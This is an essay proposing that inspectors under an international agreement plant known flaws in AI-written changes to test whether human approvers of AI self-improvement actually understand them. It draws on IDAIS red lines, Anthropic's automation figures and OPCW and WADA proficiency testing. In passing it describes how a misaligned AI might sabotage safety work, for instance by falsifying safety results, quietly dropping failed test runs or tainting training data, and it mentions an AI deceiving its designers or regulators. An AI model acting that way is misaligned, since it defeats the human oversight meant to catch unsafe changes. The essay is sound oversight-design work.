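# Using Seeded-Flaw Catch Rates to Verify Human Approval of AI Self-Improvement under an International Agreement

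## The proposed rule on human approval and what a seeded-flaw test adds

In a seeded-flaw test, an examiner hides known defects in work that someone else has to check, then counts how many the checker finds. Inspectors could run such tests at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They would hide defects in proposed changes to those systems, many of which AI now writes, and the checkers would be the people who must approve a change before it takes effect.

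In 2024, scientists proposed a rule that no AI system may improve itself without human approval. The rule does little good if the person who signs off on a change doesn't understand it, and outsiders can't easily judge that from a signature. Seeded-flaw tests are meant to help them check. No international agreement currently contains the rule or requires such tests, so anyone designing them has to draw on other fields, experiments and published proposals.

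### The red line from Beijing

The rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists, one of which took place in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines. The first, headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

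An AI system can improve itself without editing its own files, by writing code, choosing training data or designing tests for the model that will replace it. IDAIS covered that case by extending the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A definition wide enough to match would treat any change to an AI system, to its successor, or to the training and testing that produce it as a self-improvement step if AI largely proposed or made the change. The approver is the person who must consent to the step. The words "and assistance" seem to require that people also take some part in the work. As AI does more of the work, people assist less, and the rule depends more on their approval.

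To enforce its red lines, IDAIS wanted an international audit of whether each country's regulations met a common standard, with access to global markets depending on the result. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. One of the red lines was that an AI should not be able to consistently deceive its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the others. This bears directly on approval, because the person approving an AI-written change may well be reading an AI-written account of it. But the statement is not binding and does not define approval.

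A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up the Beijing rule in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* and found that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear". Their paper came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government policy, who did not write the missing criteria. The group did agree that by the time AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) do most of a developer's internal research and engineering, people at the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains its systems, tests them and assures itself that they are safe. Clymer and colleagues stated that knowing the facts is not enough, and that staff should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

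This is a demanding standard, and it is not obvious how an outsider would tell whether a developer had met it. The paper's indicators for this stage are the volume of code that agents write, the length of the tasks they can finish and how helpful staff find them. These track how much the AI does but not how much the people understand, which a seeded-flaw test is meant to measure.

### How much of the work AI already does

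Large-scale automation of AI research was still a forecast when the workshop met. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines that reached production, and Anthropic considers it conservative because its method for attributing lines to Claude has gaps.

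The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but lines are a fairly natural unit for approval because somebody has to read them. If engineers spent the same hours on review as in 2024, each line would now get about an eighth of the attention. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Looking back at earlier failures of its claude.ai service, the company estimates that such a reviewer would have spotted about one in three of the bugs that caused them. That is useful, but it means AI is both writing code and helping to approve it. One employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

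In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures that cover more than code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously.

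The 26% is Anthropic's figure about itself, graded by its own model, so the exact number deserves some caution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. At the "led" level, roughly, the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise.

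Outside evidence supports the general direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), summarising the result for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR believed much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An inspector who tests approvers would face the same difficulty.

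People see very little of this activity directly. Soni reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to IT之家, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority reach a human reviewer. These reviewers check what agents have already done rather than approve changes in advance, but the figures give an idea of the ratio of machine work to human attention.

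### Why an approval log is not enough

An approval point is the place in a developer's process where a proposed change waits for the approver's decision. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose some of these points in *How to govern self-improving AI*. Under their proposal, routine work by an AI researcher goes ahead at full speed, but changing the next model's training process or evaluations, or creating or promoting any successor model, requires a written case and human sign-off.

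Suppose an agreement adopted a rule like this, and an international inspectorate had to check compliance. The obvious record to request is the approval log, which would list an identifier for the change, the name on the account, the decision and the time. If the log is authentic, inspectors can use it to establish that somebody with the right credentials clicked "approve" before the change took effect. This is useful because it would expose a developer that skipped approval altogether.

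Inspectors can learn little from an approval record about how carefully someone reviewed a change. An engineer who spent a day on it leaves the same entry as one who read an AI-written summary or approved forty changes before lunch. Richer records help a little, but a person can leave a window open to run up reading time or have a model draft the review comments. An oral examination would be harder to fake, but it would show what the approver can explain in front of an inspector, which may have little to do with how they normally review changes.

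A planted defect is different because the right response depends on what is in the change. For example, an examiner might take a proposed change that includes a script for reporting how a model scored on a safety test, and alter the script so that it silently drops the failed runs. The accompanying summary would be accurate in every other respect. An approver who reads the script may notice the flaw, but one who reads only the summary has almost no chance of catching it except by rejecting changes at random. Real sabotage could look much the same. Clymer and colleagues list falsified results of safety experiments among the ways a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) might undermine safety work, along with tainted training data and AI graders that fail to report harmful behaviour.

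Experiments on human reviewers have partly measured how well people do at such tasks. The claim here is only that catching a seeded flaw gives evidence of a reviewer's attention and understanding that clicking to approve does not.

### A worked example

A seeded flaw is a defect that someone puts into a proposed change to see whether the approver notices it. In a hypothetical batch of ten changes, four contain one seeded flaw each. The approver rejects three of those four, naming the flaw each time, and approves the fourth. She also rejects one of the six sound changes.

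| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a seeded flaw | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound changes | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The catch rate is the share of seeded flaws approvers find and act on, here 3/4, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes they wrongly reject or flag as flawed, here 1/6, or about 17%.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are each close to useless alone. An approver who rejects every change scores 100% on both, one who approves every change scores 0% on both, and one who tosses a coin over each change will tend towards 50% on both. A catch rate well above the false-alarm rate suggests that the approver can tell flawed changes from sound ones.

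Even then, ten changes are very few. An approver who read nothing and rejected four of the ten at random would match or beat the result in the table about 12% of the time. There are 210 ways to pick four changes out of ten. Of these, 24 include exactly three of the four flawed changes and one includes all four, so the probability of catching at least three flaws is 25/210.

Scoring depends on an answer key, a secret record of which changes carry seeded flaws, what the flaws are and what counts as catching them. For the altered script, a catch might mean blocking the change or flagging the missing runs. Rejecting the change for untidy code would not count. A catch also requires action, so an approver who spotted the problem but approved the change anyway because a deadline was close would not get credit.

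The examiner knows which flaws she planted, but she doesn't know whether the other six changes, labelled "sound", are free of ordinary bugs. An approver who rejects one of them may have found a real problem. Somebody therefore has to investigate each apparent false alarm before scoring it, or approvers will be penalised for the vigilance the test is supposed to measure.

### Where diplomacy stands

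No treaty contains the Beijing rule, and no international inspectorate has the right to enter an AI developer's premises or plant flaws in its work.

Political interest in verification picked up in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal by heads of government and ministers. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Most relevant here, they ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution able, among other things, to "enable verification". They also insist on human direction, oversight and control of AI, but their text contains nothing specific on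 self-improvement or who should approve it.

The Finnish list has the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the appeal remains open for endorsement. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because the leading developers are there.

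In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to the appeal, Brakel (2026) pointed out that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves just proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also cited UN human rights chief Volker Türk's call for states to press companies for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

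Washington and Beijing have been talking separately, and Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it produced a plan for a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

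When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that both men had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war, not AI research. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge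 of military AI*, and a human can be present at a decision without understanding it.

In December the developers were still discussing self-imposed limits. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company commit not to pass certain capability limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Such a pledge would need a way to measure understanding. Three days later Ginns and colleagues judged that no verified agreement to halt development was in sight. Researchers have proposed ways for states to verify an AI agreement, but the inspectors who already use planted samples routinely work outside AI.

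## How chemical-weapons and anti-doping bodies test laboratories with planted samples

Every year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning those weapons, plants chemicals in samples and grades laboratories on how many they find. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) runs similar annual tests on the laboratories that look for banned drugs in athletes' urine and blood. Both schemes test chemists with instruments, so their results are a poor guide to how well people would review AI-written changes. Their rules are more useful because they specify who should know the answers, what counts as a find and how harshly to treat a false alarm.

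### Preparing and marking an OPCW test

OPCW inspectors sometimes bring back samples from a chemical plant or the site of an alleged attack that need outside analysis. Only designated laboratories do this work. Any laboratory in a member state can seek the status, but it has to pass regular proficiency tests to earn and keep it, according to the OPCW's web page *Designated Laboratories*.

For each test, the OPCW recruits two designated laboratories to help, one to prepare the samples and the other to evaluate the participants' reports. In its evaluation of the 56th environmental test, the OPCW (2025) gave both helpers an A once they had submitted their own reports. OPCW staff discussed the provisional grades with the participants at a meeting, then gave them two weeks to comment and to say whether they accepted their grades.

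Because the work is split, the laboratory that planted the chemicals can't favour a friendly laboratory in the marking, but it could still leak the answers beforehand.

Governments that distrust one another take part in this arrangement. Under the OPCW's tentative schedule for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025), a Belgian laboratory prepares the 59th test and a Chinese one evaluates it, while a Norwegian laboratory prepares the 60th and an American one evaluates it. In the OPCW's separate series for biomedical samples, Britain's defence laboratory prepares the 2026 test and a Chinese military medical academy evaluates it.

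The British laboratory Dstl made the samples for the 56th test. Its *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025) describes months of quality checks and realistic scenarios modelled on investigations of suspected releases. Each participant receives two sets of material, according to slides by Atas for a 2026 conference in Türkiye. Each set has a sample, a control containing known chemicals, and a "matrix blank", which is similar soil or liquid with nothing planted in it. Chemists compare the sample with the blank to tell which chemicals were already in the soil or liquid.

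Participants then have 15 calendar days from the samples' arrival to analyse them and report. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) sets this limit. Under the same criteria, the OPCW tells participants the purpose and scenario of the test, as it would with a real sample.

Laboratories know in advance when they will be tested. The OPCW (2025) called for nominations to the 58th test in July 2025, about three months before it sent out the samples, and let laboratories take it as a trial if they wished. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has taken the test each October since 2001, and about twenty of its scientists work on it, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. The scientist in charge there described getting "a little anxious" as the date approached,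 and one of Dstl's scientists spoke of "working weekends and long hours". The test therefore measures what a whole laboratory can do when it has prepared and is trying its hardest, which may be quite different from what it does in an ordinary week.

### Hits, misses and false positives

Under the 1997 criteria, a laboratory gains one point for each planted chemical it identifies and loses one for each it misses. If the original chemical has broken down completely in the sample, naming what it turned into also earns the point. Each identification must rest on at least two analytical techniques that agree, and the laboratory must attach the data.

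The demand for data affects laboratories' grades. In the 58th test, a Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven planted chemicals but scored for none of them and got a D because its data were insufficient, according to results the OPCW (2026) issued in March 2026.

A laboratory gets an A if it finds every planted chemical and supplies adequate data, and a B if it falls short on one chemical. It gets a C if it finds more chemicals than it misses, which gives it a positive point total, and a D if it finds fewer than half, which gives it a negative total.

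A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, no matter how many planted chemicals it found. In the 57th test, the OPCW (2025) credited a laboratory of Algeria's National Gendarmerie with six of the seven planted chemicals, which would normally have earned a B, but gave it an F because it had also reported a chemical that was not there. The rule is presumably so strict because the same mistake in a real investigation could lead to a false accusation that a government had used chemical weapons.

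### Results of three recent tests

The 56th test ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and used eight planted chemicals, counting one compound twice. Dstl prepared the test and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated it. Of the 26 laboratories that received grades, nine got an A, including Dstl and the Brazilian laboratory. The table compares this test with the two later ones, whose A counts also include the laboratories that helped run them.

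| | 56th (March 2025) | 57th (August 2025) | 58th (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparer | United Kingdom | Finland | South Korea |
| Evaluator | Brazil | United States | Spain |
| Planted chemicals | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| A | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F, false positive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F, no report in time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laboratories graded | 26 | 19 | 27 |

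The OPCW publishes these grades by name. In the 56th test, both Russian laboratories, the Chinese and Pakistani laboratories, and one of the three Indian laboratories found all eight chemicals. German, Spanish and South Korean laboratories got Bs, and Japan's got a C. Denmark's emergency-management laboratory got a D after reporting four chemicals without enough data for any of them. A year later, a single OPCW table listed both Livermore and Iran's Defense Chemical Research Laboratory with an A.

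So governments do let an international body publish the poor results of their military laboratories. This is an encouraging precedent for publishing AI developers' scores, although a letter grade reveals little about how a laboratory works. The OPCW does not, however, disclose which laboratories analyse which samples from real cases.

In the 56th test, all 16 laboratories that submitted a report and fell short of an A had missed the same compound, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide, and five of them had missed nothing else. Seven of the 23 laboratories that reported got an A, and 12 would have if Dstl had left that compound out.

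The 57th test, which began a month after the OPCW printed those answers, included a close chemical relative of the earlier compound. At least 11 of the 16 laboratories that submitted reports missed it, including a Polish laboratory that had found the earlier compound. The concentrations or the surrounding material may have differed, so this is weak evidence about whether laboratories learn from published answers. It is better evidence that a score depends heavily on what the examiner plants. Leaving out the helpers, 7 of 24 participants got an A in the 56th test, 2 of 17 in the 57th and 12 of 25 in the 58th. Different laboratories took part each time, but differences in skill alone seem unlikely to explain such large changes within a year. An inspectorate that set one fixed pass mark for approvers would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because software flaws vary at least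 as much as chemicals do.

### Earning and losing designation

Under the rules in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory seeking designation must score three As, or two As and one B, in its last three consecutive tests. It must also have an accredited quality system and have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Once designated, it normally has to take a test every calendar year.

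Because a B allows one miss, the rule amounts to no more than one miss in three tests, or in roughly two dozen planted chemicals, with no false positives at all. This is stricter than it may sound. Suppose a laboratory has a 95% chance of finding each of 24 chemicals, independently of the others. The chance of at most one miss is

0.95²⁴ + 24 × 0.05 × 0.95²³ ≈ 0.66,

so a fairly good laboratory would fail about a third of the time. With a 90% chance per chemical, it would pass only about 29% of the time. The calculation treats all chemicals as equally hard, which the 56th test shows they are not, and even a clean run of 24 would leave some doubt about the true rate, which a confidence bound would express. But it gives an idea of how much the OPCW demands.

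The OPCW may temporarily suspend a designated laboratory that does badly, or withdraw its designation. In either case it stops sending the laboratory real samples, though the laboratory may still do other work. In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries and had suspended four of them. The four are probably one laboratory each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, whose recent grades fell short of the three-test rule. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) listed 30 laboratories, including Algeria's, which was no longer on the list in 2026 after receiving a grade of F.

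Under a 2015 decision, the OPCW can credit a laboratory with an A for a test it did not take, so the record does not consist only of test results.

A laboratory that misses a chemical or reports one that wasn't in the sample must also explain the cause to the OPCW, and say what it has done about it, before it can enter the next test. If the remedy doesn't work, the OPCW's Director-General may reconsider the laboratory's status. The explanation is probably one of the more valuable parts of the scheme, because a grade alone doesn't show whether a laboratory lacked an instrument, misread a spectrum or ran out of time, and each problem needs a different fix.

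### WADA's disguised samples

Laboratories always know when the OPCW is testing them. WADA tries to avoid this by disguising some of its test samples as ordinary work.

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) requires an anti-doping laboratory to perform satisfactorily in WADA's External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) to keep its accreditation. Under Article 6.1.1, WADA regularly sends laboratories urine and blood samples through a contractor, including blind, double-blind and educational samples. A separate technical document sets the number and composition of the samples. A revised version of the standard takes effect on 1 January 2027.

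A blind sample comes from WADA's supplier, so the laboratory knows it is a test but does not know what is in it. A double-blind sample comes from a testing authority, which also sends the laboratory athletes' samples, and looks exactly like one of those. According to a WADA explainer, the agency recruits anti-doping organisations it considers reliable to add double-blind samples to their own testing programmes. They deliver the samples under strict deadlines and chain-of-custody rules, which record who has handled each one. The laboratory then analyses and reports on the sample as it would any other.

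WADA called its double-blind programme the "gold standard" for measuring a laboratory's competence. WADA was praising its own scheme, but the reasoning is sound, because a laboratory that can't tell the test samples from the rest of its work must do all of it carefully or risk failing the test.

Double-blind samples seem to be a minority. Barroso (2023), a senior WADA official, described the blind programme as three rounds of five samples a year. WADA expects each laboratory to analyse at least 20 EQAS samples a year, so if both figures still hold, at least five come from outside the blind programme. The small number of double-blind samples reflects how much cooperation each one needs.

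Under the 2027 standard, WADA may also send a laboratory extra samples after a poor result, to check that the laboratory has fixed the problem, or when WADA has received credible information that it is underperforming. At a major event, WADA may work with the organisers or the relevant sports federation to submit double-blind samples, which the laboratory must analyse satisfactorily to be allowed to do the event's testing.

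### How WADA penalises errors and guards against cheating

WADA gives laboratories penalty points for errors, on a scale set out in a separate technical document. A laboratory that accumulates too many points may be suspended or banned from performing particular analyses. Separately from the points, the standard limits how many false results a laboratory can report in twelve months before it risks the same penalties.

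| Errors in twelve months that may lead to suspension or a restriction | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| In EQAS samples alone | 2 | 3 |
| In EQAS samples and routine work together | 3 | 4 |

Any combination of four false positives and misses has the same effect. WADA counts only errors with unrelated root causes, so if a laboratory gets three samples wrong because of one faulty procedure, that counts as one error. The error still counts if the laboratory has since corrected the problem. A single false positive in routine work may be enough for suspension if it had consequences for an athlete.

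Some anti-doping results are measured quantities, so the examiner also has to make a statistical judgement about how far a laboratory's result may be from the expected number. In *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*, Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024) proposed a method designed for these measurements because WADA had been using generic ones.

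Collusion is easier to prevent with double-blind samples than with blind ones. Two laboratories that know which samples are the test could, in principle, compare results before reporting them, but if the samples are disguised, neither would know which results to compare. WADA says that it alone knows what the samples contain, but a contractor supplies them, so presumably some of the contractor's staff know too.

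The remaining safeguards cover the laboratory's general conduct. The standard requires a laboratory to be administratively and operationally independent, and its staff to protect the integrity of the anti-doping programme. A breach of either requirement can lead to suspension. WADA may also visit unannounced, ask for test samples to be analysed on the spot, and take athletes' samples for another laboratory to reanalyse. These measures make cheating harder but not impossible. The Moscow anti-doping laboratory, for example, covered up doping while it held WADA accreditation.

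### What carries over to AI developers

WADA's disguised samples are the closest match to what an AI inspectorate would need. The main worry about approvers is that they sign off routine changes without reading them. A test announced three months ahead would almost entirely miss this, because the developer could assign its best engineers to the review and give them plenty of time. An announced test could still reveal a serious problem if those engineers failed, but passing would be little evidence about how ordinary approvals are done.

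Planted changes would be harder to deliver secretly to an AI developer than planted samples are to an anti-doping laboratory. Anti-doping laboratories receive their samples from outside organisations, so WADA can hide a planted one among them. At an AI developer, proposed changes mostly come from the company's own staff and AI agents. A planted change would have to enter the queue through somebody inside the company or through the software that manages the queue, and either route gives the developer a chance to find out about it.

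Several of the OPCW's practices would work here with little change. One person can write the flaws and another can judge whether an approver caught them. Just as a laboratory must support a find with data, an approver would have to name the flaw. Inspectors would learn from a remedial report after each miss whether the approver lacked time, expertise or the right tools. The OPCW grades a laboratory rather than a chemist, which suggests scoring an approval point as a whole. Approvers might resent this less than individual marks, and it would suit companies where several people review the same change.

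The agreement should not copy how these bodies treat false positives. The OPCW fails a laboratory for a single one, and WADA tolerates fewer of them than misses, because both bodies are protecting a government or an athlete who might be innocent. When an approver wrongly blocks a sound change, the result is usually some delay, while a missed flaw could put a sabotaged safety test into use. An approver who faced automatic failure for one false alarm would learn to keep quiet about doubts, which would defeat the purpose of requiring human approval. False alarms must still count against an approver, but probably less than misses.

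It is also easier to agree on a chemical's identity than on whether a training script is flawed. Participants report a structural formula and, where there is one, a registry number, and chemists in different countries will agree on whether these match what the preparer put in. But an approver who let through a script that drops failed runs might insist that those runs were invalid and the script was right to drop them. There is also no good equivalent of the matrix blank, because a change with no planted flaw may still have ordinary bugs.

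The OPCW can send the same material to every laboratory, so it can compare their results directly and see when a low score reflects a hard chemical. It can also publish the answers afterwards, because they contain no trade secrets. A convincing planted change to AI code has to fit one developer's code and methods, which are among the things the developer most wants to protect. The same flaw would often make no sense at another developer, so the two developers' catch rates would not be directly comparable. An American developer also seems unlikely to let Chinese engineers grade its reviews of training code, even though American and Chinese laboratories grade other laboratories' chemical tests.

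Such tests also take years to develop. The OPCW held seven exercises and one trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024, and the ricin test that the OPCW (2026) reported on in March 2026 was only the second trial. An AI inspectorate might move faster, since software is quicker to make and send than toxin samples, but it would be unwise to attach penalties to the first round.

The largest difference is in the motives of those being tested. Laboratories apply for designation or accreditation because it brings them work and standing, and the OPCW tests them so that it can trust their analysis of somebody else's samples. An AI developer may itself be the party under suspicion. An agreement could imitate designation by allowing only developers with good enough results to carry out self-improvement steps. This would give developers a reason to do well, but also a much stronger reason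 to cheat than a laboratory has, because suspension would halt their most valuable work. A laboratory that dislikes the OPCW's terms can choose not to apply, but a developer would have to let the testers in, so the agreement would have to give inspectors a legal right of access.

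## The access inspectors would need

An agreement that required seeded-flaw tests would have to give inspectors a list of every approval point and approver, a definition of the changes that need approval, a running count of those changes, the right to insert test items whenever they choose, and access to records of approvers' decisions. These requirements are inferred from what the tests need. The closest existing example is the access that four outside groups negotiated with OpenAI in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups are evaluating model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, which leaves out the people who approve changes.

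### From the declaration to the records

The developer would start by declaring its approval points. For each one, it would list who can approve a change, how many of them must agree, which changes arrive there, and what software holds them. It should also say what approvers normally see, because reviewing a two-paragraph AI summary is a different job from reviewing the code. The developer would have to update the declaration within days when teams reorganise or people leave.

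Some approvers may work outside the company. In a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Ginns and colleagues propose that any of several monitoring systems could freeze an AI researcher's work, and that only a person on an external review panel could release it. Releasing a freeze is a form of approval, so the declaration should also include the panel's members, and inspectors should be able to test them.

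The count of changes is useful even before anyone plants a flaw. Suppose a developer declares an approval point with five approvers and 2,000 changes in a quarter of 65 working days. Each approver would decide on about six changes a day. If a change takes two hours to read properly, reading alone would take each approver about twelve hours a day, and inspectors would have good reason to doubt the approvals. Inspectors could also compare the count with the number of changes that took effect. If more changes took effect than the developer declared, that would suggest a hidden route around the approval point.

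The right to insert items would probably be the hardest to obtain. The developer would have to give the inspectorate a way to add changes to the queue that look like any others, and forbid the few staff who maintain this mechanism from telling approvers. The inspectorate would keep the record of the planted flaws and choose when to insert them. Approvers could relax after each test if tests came at fixed intervals, but if a test were equally likely every day, they couldn't use the last one to predict the next.

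*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial precedent. It lists unannounced assessments, at the evaluator's discretion, among the options for timing, but recommends a continuous presence instead. A continuous presence makes surprise easier to arrange but doesn't guarantee it.

After each test, inspectors would need the decision, the time, the approver's reasons and a copy of what the approver had on screen. They would need the same records for a sample of ordinary changes, partly to investigate apparent false alarms. Under the Centre's structure, an AI doing research could act only through a gateway, which is digital infrastructure that is not itself an AI model. The gateway would write every action to a tamper-evident record, and somebody outside the company would hold a copy. Inspectors could take their counts from this record and perhaps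 insert test items through the gateway as well. But Ginns and colleagues designed the gateway to record the AI's actions, so an agreement would have to extend it to record the approvers' actions too.

### Which changes need approval

A change counts as a self-improvement step only if AI largely proposed or made it, but this condition no longer excludes many changes. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so almost any change there could meet it. The definition therefore has to depend mainly on what the change affects. Too broad a definition will give approvers more changes than they can read, while too narrow a one will let the developer make important changes without asking anyone.

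There are no agreed signals for when recursive self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause in development. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, acknowledged this in August 2026 when it announced a project on the subject with an initial grant of $875,000. One of the project's aims is to find risk thresholds that people can act on, according to the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*.

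The project's first article, by Jackson in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Sorting projects by configuration could help determine which ones an agreement should cover. An approver has the narrower problem of judging whether a particular change needs a decision.

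*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", Huxiu, 2026), a column from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, proposes five levels that are also based on what the AI system does.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and modifies structure | Limits on resources and permissions, mandatory outside tests |
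| 4 | Most of the research and development process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development in principle; joint international evaluation of all experiments |

The columnist adds four "gates", one of which requires human approval for all major changes at deployment. The word "major" would leave developers considerable discretion. The column also criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's own schemes for starting from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, without dividing the self-improvement loop into separately controllable parts. Still, Clymer and colleagues noted that the safety policies of several large companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, cover risks from autonomous AI improvement.

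The Centre's scheme is more useful for seeded-flaw tests because human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers before a project begins, and reserve human sign-off for those that are harder to reverse. A monitoring model from the same provider checks every action. A second monitor, from a different AI provider, must sign off every non-routine action and checks samples of the routine ones.

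If a researcher marks a change to a safety test as routine, no approver sees it, and even a perfect catch rate at the approval point would not reflect the mistake. Inspectors would therefore have to see how the developer sorted its work and sample the routine tier themselves.

A workable definition might say that a change needs approval if AI largely proposed or made it and it affects any of the following:

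- the training process or training data of a current or future model
- the tests by which people judge a model
- the monitoring of AI agents, or what those agents have permission to do
- the creation or promotion of a successor model.

This suggestion builds on the Centre's examples and deliberately sets no minimum size for a change. If an agent makes ten edits to a safety test, each dropping 3% of the remaining cases, each edit looks trivial, but together they remove about 26% of the test (1 − 0.97¹⁰). For the same reason, a change that nobody has classified should count as needing approval.

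The sign-off that Ginns and colleagues want for every successor model is probably the most consequential approval, but it is hard to test. A developer that promotes four models a year would produce at most four results, even if inspectors planted a flaw in every written case, and few governments would want inspectors to disrupt every promotion. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on the many smaller changes that feed into a new model.

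The Centre's structure relies on human sign-off but includes no measure of how good that sign-off is. Its designers tested the structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on behaviour AI systems had shown in real experiments, and found that it would stop three before they took effect. This paper exercise tested the design as a whole, so it gives little idea of how often a tired engineer would miss a flaw in a written case.

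### What published verification proposals offer

Most research on how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement is about computer chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and chips are easier to find than code.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to locate AI chips, to check that known chips are not performing a large training run, and to confirm that a model evaluation is authentic. Many of the better technical methods need years of development. In the meantime, they argued, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, such as by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras. Scher and Thiergart also thought whistleblower programmes and interviews would work for verifying a wide range of claims.

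The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart did this work, later drafted an agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. Because the agreement's main purpose is to halt such research, it has less need for a way to judge the people who approve research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices that would intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The layers that rely on people would need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers solve several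 open problems.

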